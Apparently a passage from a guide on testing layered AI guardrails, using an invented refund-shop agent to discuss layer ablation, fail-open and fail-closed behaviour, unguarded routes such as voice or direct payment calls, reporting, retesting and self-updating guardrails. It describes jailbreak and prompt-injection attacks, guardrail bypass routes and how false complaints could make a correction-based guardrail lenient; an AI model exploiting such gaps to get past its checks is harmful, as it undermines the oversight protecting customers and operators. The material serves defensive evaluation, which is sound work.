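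| What happens to prompts meant for the classifier | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The system treats them as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the system blocks them unless a release rule applies | 135 |
| The gateway's normal fallback treats them as malicious | 12 |

A report could therefore credit the same classifier with 12 decisions or 674. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend also leaving the layer in place and fixing its verdict, first to "malicious" on every case and then to "benign". This showed that the classifier's verdict could affect only 152 decisions in their gateway, all on attacks, so even a perfect classifier could not have done better than one that labelled every case malicious.

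The classifier's position was the problem. About 97% of the prompts that reached it were attacks, and the gateway's strict rules blocked nearly all the rest regardless of its decision. A much stronger classifier changed 16 decisions in the same position and 1,015 in an earlier layer. This is only one system, but any company that removes the second stage of a two-stage guardrail has to say whether the cases flagged by the first stage are now blocked or allowed.

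A layer can also get credit for stopping the test instead of the attack. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built simulated chatbots with no defences, a refusal filter alone, budget controls alone, and a full stack. The budget controls limited the length of answers, the choice of model and the rate of requests. These are the numbers of vulnerabilities that an automated scanner found:

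| Kind of harm | No defences | Refusal filter alone | Budget controls alone | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaked system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The budget controls appeared to stop jailbreaks because the scanner sent requests fast enough to hit the rate limit. They never examine what a prompt asks for. In a separate test with 60 prompts, the budget controls and the full stack each appeared to block at least 98%. When Maiorano slowed the requests down, the budget controls blocked none and the full stack blocked 10%.

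The chatbots were very simple, so the numbers are weak evidence about real products, but the testing mistake would be easy to repeat. The shop should send requests as fast as a real attacker would and record which layer blocked each one.

### Choosing which configurations to test

Suppose the refund shop now has seven layers: a limit on blocked attempts, an input guardrail, a return-window check, a check on each account's total refunds, an action guardrail, staff review of large refunds, and an output guardrail. If each layer can only be on or off, there are 2⁷ = 128 configurations. With a choice of three thresholds for each layer when it is on, there are 4⁷ = 16,384.

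The shop doesn't need to run most of these configurations. If a layer only reads a case and returns a score, the shop can record that score once for every fixed case, with blocking off, and then calculate the results of any combination of thresholds. This doesn't work for a layer that changes the text or depends on what earlier layers block, and the shop also can't use it to learn how an attacker or the agent would respond to blocking. The best of thousands of combinations will look better than it is, partly by luck, so the shop has to confirm its choice on new cases.

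Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, used a similar process of elimination on 19 attacks and 15 defences. They chose the most effective attacks from groups of similar ones, giving each attack in a group the same number of queries. Within each stage, they then dropped the defences and combinations of defences that most harmed ordinary answers. They tested the rest against the chosen attacks and combined the best ones across stages.

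This method may drop a layer that does poorly alone but catches what the others miss, as the pattern rules did in Yang's study. Eliminating a configuration for raising too many false alarms is safer, because adding layers that can only block won't remove those alarms.

Live tests and adaptive attacks take much more work, so the shop might limit them to 20 configurations:

| Configurations | Number | Main test |
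|---|---|---|
| Public agent and staff agent, exactly as shipped | 2 | Full test against the specification, including adaptive attacks |
| Public agent with one layer removed | 7 | Adaptive attacks and ordinary tasks |
| Public agent with two layers removed | 5 of 21 | Adaptive attacks and ordinary tasks |
| Other combinations that check whether layers work together | 5 | Ordinary tasks |
| Public agent with no layers | 1 | Adaptive attacks, as a baseline |

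Testing starts with the shipped configurations because customers and staff will use them. The attacker should start afresh on each configuration, since prompts tuned against the full stack may not work best once a layer is removed.

*Removing one layer or two.* Removing layers one at a time can hide how much they depend on each other. Here are invented results for an adaptive attacker with 500 goals:

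| Layers removed | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| None | 12 (2.4%) |
| Output guardrail | 12 (2.4%) |
| Input guardrail | 31 (6.2%) |
| Action guardrail | 44 (8.8%) |
| Input and action guardrails | 160 (32%) |

Removing the input guardrail adds 19 successful attacks, and removing the action guardrail adds 32. Removing both brings the total to 160, rather than the 63 expected if the effects added up, because each guardrail had been catching many of the attacks the other missed. The shop would need a test on leaked information to see the output guardrail's value.

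The effect can be just as strong when testers add layers. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested defences for a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. A document filter contributed 0.435 on its own, but only 0.148 when a later layer was already checking the answers, because both dealt with the same poisoned passages.

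Testing all 21 pairs would take a lot of work. The shop should start with pairs that protect against the same harm, pairs in which one layer changes the other's input, and pairs that could fail together because they run on the same server or use the same model.

Maiorano suggests fractional factorial or Plackett–Burman designs for larger stacks. These estimate each layer's average effect from a small, balanced selection of configurations. Eight configurations can be enough for seven on-off layers, but they mix each layer's own effect with interactions between pairs of layers. Sixteen can separate the layers' own effects from these interactions, but not all the interactions from one another. Most of these configurations have about half the layers off, and the shop would never ship them. The shop can answer its questions more directly by removing layers from the real stack.

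One reason to test the whole stack is that a layer may stop working when another one surrounds it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a stack of four defences for an agent's memory. Wrapping them around one another cut one off from the stored data, and it failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

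Six configurations are enough to try every pair of the shop's layers in all four combinations of on and off:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on blocked attempts | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| Input guardrail | on | off | on | on | off | off |
| Return-window check | on | off | off | on | on | off |
| Total-refunds check | on | off | off | off | on | on |
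| Action guardrail | on | on | off | off | off | on |
| Staff review | on | on | off | on | off | off |
| Output guardrail | on | off | on | off | on | off |

The first configuration is the public agent as shipped, so this adds only five. The shop would run a few ordinary tasks in each and check the logs to see that every active layer received its input and returned a verdict. This set works well for finding broken combinations but is too small for estimating how much security each layer adds.

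### When a guardrail times out or fails

A stack with a guardrail offline is also a configuration, even if nobody planned it. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, distinguishes systems that fail closed, rejecting requests when a check is unavailable, from systems that fail open, skipping the check and carrying on.

Failing open and failing closed both have drawbacks. If the action guardrail times out on 0.5% of checks, independently, about 14% of conversations with 30 checks will include at least one time-out. If the system fails open, each of those conversations will have at least one unchecked action. If it fails closed and stops the conversation, the shop will go far over its 1% limit on false alarms. Retrying each timed-out check once would cut the 14% to less than 0.1% if time-outs were independent, but they often happen together when a server is overloaded.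 An attacker may also be able to cause them on purpose.

The shop can reduce this drawback by choosing how to respond to a failed check for each kind of action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) does this for robots. Its guardrail rejects ordinary actions when data is missing or a check fails, but a separate policy can permit a few emergency actions, such as stopping or calling for human help. The paper also warns that a crash in the checking program must not let the robot carry out the unchecked action. When a check fails at the shop, refunds should wait, but the agent could still lock an account that a customer reports as stolen.

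To test this, the shop should cause each fault deliberately in its copy of the system:

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The action guardrail takes too long | The refund waits for staff. |
| A guardrail returns an empty or unreadable verdict | The software treats it as a failed check, not as approval. |
| The input guardrail goes offline | The agent stops taking refund requests but can still give general information. |
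| A guardrail comes back after an outage | The software checks waiting refunds before paying them, and pays each only once. |
| Too many cases are waiting for staff | Refunds wait longer, and none goes through automatically. |

The shop should also run these tests under heavy traffic, when outages are more likely. It can use the results from removing one layer to estimate the effect of an outage. In the invented example above, if the action guardrail failed open, the attack success rate would be about 8.8%, above the shop's 5% limit.

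### Routes around a guardrail

Even a guardrail that works perfectly will miss requests that never reach it. Microsoft says in its documentation that its content filtering system for Azure does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A company that added voice messages to a filtered text service might wrongly assume that the filter covered them too.

A route past the guardrails can also open after a software update. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) describes guardrails that stay switched on while the information they need moves to a different field, or becomes available only after the check. The settings page would look normal, and the guardrail would still pass when tested on its own.

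The shop should list every way to request or issue a refund, including chat, email, voice messages, the staff tool and direct calls to the payment service. It can send the same improper test refund through each one and check the logs to confirm that the guardrail received the full request and that its verdict decided the outcome. The test takes a few minutes to automate and is worth repeating after every update. The best protection is to have the payment service itself reject any refund without a valid approval, whichever route it took.

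## Reporting the result and repeating the test

The people who rely on a guardrail test usually weren't there when it ran. At the refund shop they might include managers, an insurer or another company thinking of buying the same guardrails. They need to know what the testers did and whether the result still applies to the system in use.

### What a report must contain

A good report largely repeats the specification: the exact system, the policy, the attacker's access and budget, and the limits. Testers then add versions, dates, the number of cases behind each rate, and 95% intervals. They should report misses and false alarms at the same thresholds, with separate results for each kind of harm and for long runs.

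Minor settings can affect how readers interpret a result. *AI Security Leaderboard* lists how much reasoning each model did before answering, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two most secure models, at a medium level and the others at higher levels. Readers can tell that these two did not have an easier test, because the lower setting should have made them easier to break.

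A report should also list exclusions and replacements. Maple and colleagues selected ten systems for the MLCommons benchmark but tested eight, because a hosting service changed which models it offered. They ran 12 attacks and left one out of the results because their judge could not score it properly. When an attack produced invalid prompts, they replaced those with prompts from another attack in the same category. These replacements could make a category of attack look more effective than it is, because a real attacker would also get some invalid prompts.

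### A one-page report for the refund agent

All the details and figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Public refund agent, release 14, with all seven layers on. An appendix lists the agent's model, instructions and tools, and each layer's version and threshold. |
| Dates | 2 to 20 November 2026 |
| Policy | Refund policy, version 6 |
| Attacker | A customer, or an outsider who plants text in an attachment. Sees only replies and has ten attempts per goal. Results are for the most successful of three attackers. |
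| Scoring | Payment records and action logs. People read every case that might involve leaked information. |
| Excluded | Three long harmful runs in which the test payment service crashed |
| Not tested | Staff agent, voice messages, languages other than English, attackers with a private copy of a guardrail, runs of more than 80 steps |
| Expires | When the system or policy changes, when someone finds a new attack that works, or on 28 February 2027 |

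| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, known kinds of harm | 14 of 1,280 (1.1%) | 0.7% to 1.8% | 2% | Pass |
| Misses, unseen harm: other customers' details | 11 of 240 (4.6%) | 2.6% to 8.0% | 10% | Pass |
| Misses, unseen harm: loyalty-point fraud | 17 of 240 (7.1%) | 4.5% to 11.0% | 10% | Fail |
| Misses, harmful runs of 30 steps or more | 14 of 500 (2.8%) | 1.7% to 4.6% | 5% | Pass |
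| Successful attacks | 12 of 500 goals (2.4%) | 1.4% to 4.1% | 5% | Pass |
| False alarms, all acceptable conversations | 15 of 2,600 (0.6%) | 0.3% to 0.9% | 1% | Pass |
| False alarms, acceptable conversations of 30 steps or more | 21 of 2,600 (0.8%) | 0.5% to 1.2% | 1% | Fail |
| Added delay | 0.7 seconds | – | 1 second | Pass |

The system fails on two lines, although every measured rate is below its limit. If the shop pooled the two unseen kinds of harm, it would report 28 misses in 480 cases, with an upper end of 8.3%, and the report would no longer show the failure on loyalty points.

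The three excluded runs could also change a verdict. If the guardrails had missed the fraud in all three, the count would be 17 misses in 503 long harmful runs, and the upper end of the interval would rise to 5.3%, above the limit. The shop should repeat those runs before it reports a pass.

### What two developers disclose

In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and shows how results against adaptive attackers change with the number of attempts. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not score well on them just by learning that model's style of attack. But OpenAI ran these tests without Astra's production guardrails, and also left guardrails out when it compared how often its models refuse harmless requests.

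In each section of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states which of the two models it tested. The labels are not entirely clear, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in one place and none in another. In the summary, Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that Fable 5.1's cyber guardrails raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.

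When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it also published a list of the cyber harms that it did and did not design the classifiers to block. Outside testers need such a list to tell a miss from a request that the policy allows.

The earlier card for Fable 5 reports that, with its guardrails on, the model did about as well on cyber tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when the guardrails detect such a task. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the version for approved users, scored far higher. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good measure of how much ability the guardrails withhold from people who ask openly, but it doesn't measure what someone could get by disguising the request.

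A buyer can't use the two September cards to rank the companies' guardrails. OpenAI's main jailbreak figures are for the model alone, and Anthropic's summary compares false alarms only across its own models. It would help if the companies reported results for each configuration, as GovAI recommends. Most buyers would benefit most from seeing the complete system's miss rate and its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, both measured at the thresholds customers get.

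### Publishing results without publishing attacks

Outsiders can check a test most easily if they have its prompts and code. But attackers can use the same material, and developers can train on it until their systems pass without becoming more secure in general.

MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, its judge's error rates, each system's overall grade, and results for each kind of harm averaged over all systems. It reserves the attack prompts, the code and the judge's exact configuration for authorised auditors and researchers. This is a reasonable compromise if outsiders carry out the reviews. So far, Maple and colleagues report one review of the attack code, by an organisation that belongs to MLCommons. A review by someone with no connection to the benchmark would be more convincing.

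MLCommons also withholds each system's results for individual kinds of harm, for a different reason. One of its members argued that such sensitive results should appear only with margins of error, and the current judge is too inaccurate to provide adequate ones. This frustrates buyers, but a precise-looking ranking based on 24 underlying requests per kind of harm could easily mislead them.

FAR.AI sent its full report to AI developers before publishing a redacted version. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version. The refund shop could similarly publish its counts, keep its attack prompts private, and pay an outside tester to rerun a random sample of the prompts.

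### When a result expires

Because a test result applies only to the configuration tested, the shop should decide in advance what to repeat after each kind of change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New agent or guardrail model | The full test |
| New policy | Relabel the cases, run reversed-rule tests, and measure misses and false alarms again |
| New tool or permission | Check every route to the tool, then run live tasks and attacks that use it |
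| New threshold | Recalculate errors from recorded scores, then repeat the live tests and adaptive attacks |
| New attack | Try the attack and variations of it, then let an adaptive attacker start from it |
| Different customers or traffic | Measure false alarms on a new sample |

A guardrail can change while the model's name stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5, which was already on sale, and cut its biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Earlier measurements of its biology guardrails, including the miss rate, no longer applied after the update. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two separate October 2026 updates involving GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model related to Astra.

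Old reports may need corrections too. The dated change log in OpenAI's card for Astra records, for example, that a faulty test setup made some health scores wrong. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch. Testers comparing a new system with an old one should therefore rerun the test on the old one if they can, instead of copying its published score.

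Some changes are unannounced, as when an older model answered some of the requests in Yang's study of stacked guardrails. The shop can watch for them by running the same 200 test cases through its guardrails every night and comparing the verdicts. A change that affects 2% of such cases has about a 98% chance of altering at least one of the 200 verdicts. A few guardrails give different answers to the same input, so the shop should first measure how many verdicts change on a normal night.

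A new release needs the full test because safeguards can improve in one domain without improving in others. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that ten of the 500 expert-guided attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number of universal attacks was similar or higher on Grok 4.5. Random search also found more universal attacks overall on the new version.

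The total did not reveal the improvement in biology, but anyone who had retested only biology would have concluded that the new release had fixed the problem.

The biology result may also overstate that improvement. FAR.AI's judge missed about a third of harmful biology responses, so the ten attacks on Grok 4.3 probably only just reached the 75% success rate that counts as universal. A modest improvement could therefore have pushed them all below that threshold. Comparing the average success rate of those ten attacks on each version would measure the change better.

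How much each layer contributes can also change from one release to the next. OpenAI strengthened its system-level guardrails for GPT-5.6, partly by adding activation classifiers. For Astra, it put more work into the model's own resistance to misuse. A tester who assumed the contributions had stayed the same could credit an improvement to the wrong layer.

### Checking a repair

Suppose the shop tries to fix its guardrails' weakness on loyalty-point fraud by training them on the 17 cases they missed. Blocking those 17 afterwards is the least it should expect. It also needs new frauds and new harmless cases that nobody used in the repair. Here are invented results:

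| Test cases | Blocked before | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 frauds used for the repair | 0 | 17 |
| 300 new frauds that use the same methods | 279 | 297 |
| 300 new frauds that use other methods | 276 | 279 |
| 300 honest questions about loyalty points | 6 | 33 |
| 2,600 ordinary conversations | 15 | 16 |

The repair works on the methods in the 17 examples but barely helps with others. It also raises false alarms on honest questions about loyalty points from 2% to 11%. The ordinary conversations would not have shown this, because few customers ask about loyalty points. The shop could add honest questions and a wider range of frauds to the training data, then test again on another new set. If it keeps adjusting the guardrails until they pass the same 900 new cases, the results will no longer show how well the guardrails handle unfamiliar cases.

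The shop should also rerun its tests on other kinds of harm, much as OpenAI tests its new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Once the guardrails have been trained on loyalty-point fraud, it is no longer an unseen harm. It then falls under the shop's stricter 2% limit, and the shop needs a different kind of harm for its next unseen-harm test.

### Guardrails that learn from new attacks

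Some researchers want guardrails to make these repairs automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small guardrail that looks for prompts unlike its training data. It measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from the averages for safe and unsafe training prompts. If a prompt lies farther away than 99% of the training prompts, the guardrail treats it as unfamiliar and trains on it.

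To test the AdaptiveGuard guardrail, researchers disguised 1,050 unsafe prompts with ten kinds of attack. AdaptiveGuard flagged about 95% of them as unfamiliar. For each kind of attack, the researchers trained it on some of the prompts, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. It typically reached its best block rate after two training steps, compared with four for LlamaGuard. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on 954 ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

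Learning from two examples is impressive, but AdaptiveGuard may have learned to block the disguise instead of the harm. The 50 test prompts used the same disguise as the training prompts, and the harmless test prompts had no disguise. One attack, for example, translates requests into Zulu. A guardrail that blocked every message in Zulu would stop this attack every time without raising a false alarm in this test. Disguising some harmless prompts in the same way would test for this problem.

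The F1 score is also less reassuring than it seems. Two thirds of the ordinary prompts were unsafe, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score about 80% if F1 was calculated for the unsafe class, as is usual. When Yang and colleagues updated all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, the model blocked every attack and scored 80.0%. A guardrail that had learned to block everything would get the same results, and reporting the miss and false alarm rates separately would show whether this one had.

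Yang and colleagues also updated one copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten attacks in turn, testing it on each attack right after training on it. It blocked every test prompt. They conclude that it retains what it learned about earlier attacks, but this test does not show whether it could still block the first attack after learning the tenth.

In live use, a person would also have to label the prompts that AdaptiveGuard flags as unfamiliar before it learns from them. The updates in the experiment used only real attacks, but the reported precision implies that AdaptiveGuard flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. At that rate, it would flag about 350 acceptable conversations a week at the refund shop. If it treated them all as attacks, the updates would train it to block honest customers.

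### Guardrails that learn from user corrections

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guardrail's model unchanged and turns user corrections into written rules for it to read. Broad rules cover many situations, and narrower ones handle similar cases that need different verdicts. For example, staff may share routine information with a colleague, but not a client's insurance details.

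LiSA uses a broad rule only after enough corrections support it. If s corrections agree with the rule and c disagree, its confidence is:

**confidence = 5th percentile of the Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution**

The rule takes effect once its confidence reaches 0.55. With s corrections and no disagreement, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), which is 0.549 after four corrections and 0.607 after five. A single complaint therefore can't change the guardrail's behaviour through a broad rule, which needs at least five corrections.

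Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of privacy and agent-safety cases, and gave LiSA the correct verdict for each mistake. They kept all variants of a scenario together, so none of the test cases was a reworded training case. The average F1 score over both verdicts rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When a random 20% of the corrections were wrong, the score reached 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the confidence rule. This is good evidence that waiting for more support protects a guardrail from random mistakes in the corrections.

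However, the confidence score can count unrelated corrections as support for a rule. LiSA groups all of a day's corrections when it writes new broad rules, and Kim and colleagues count each correction as support for every new rule with the same verdict. If seven corrections are "allow" and one is "refuse", a new "allow" rule can take effect at once, even if only one of the seven concerned the rule's subject. Counting only corrections about the same subject would be safer.

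Real corrections are also likely to be biased rather than wrong at random. At the refund shop, honest customers will complain when a guardrail blocks them, but a fraudster who gets paid won't report the mistake. Fraudsters could also file false complaints from several accounts. Both would make the guardrails more lenient over time. The shop should add frauds that staff find in payment records to the corrections, and test each new set of rules on fresh frauds and honest requests before using it on customers.
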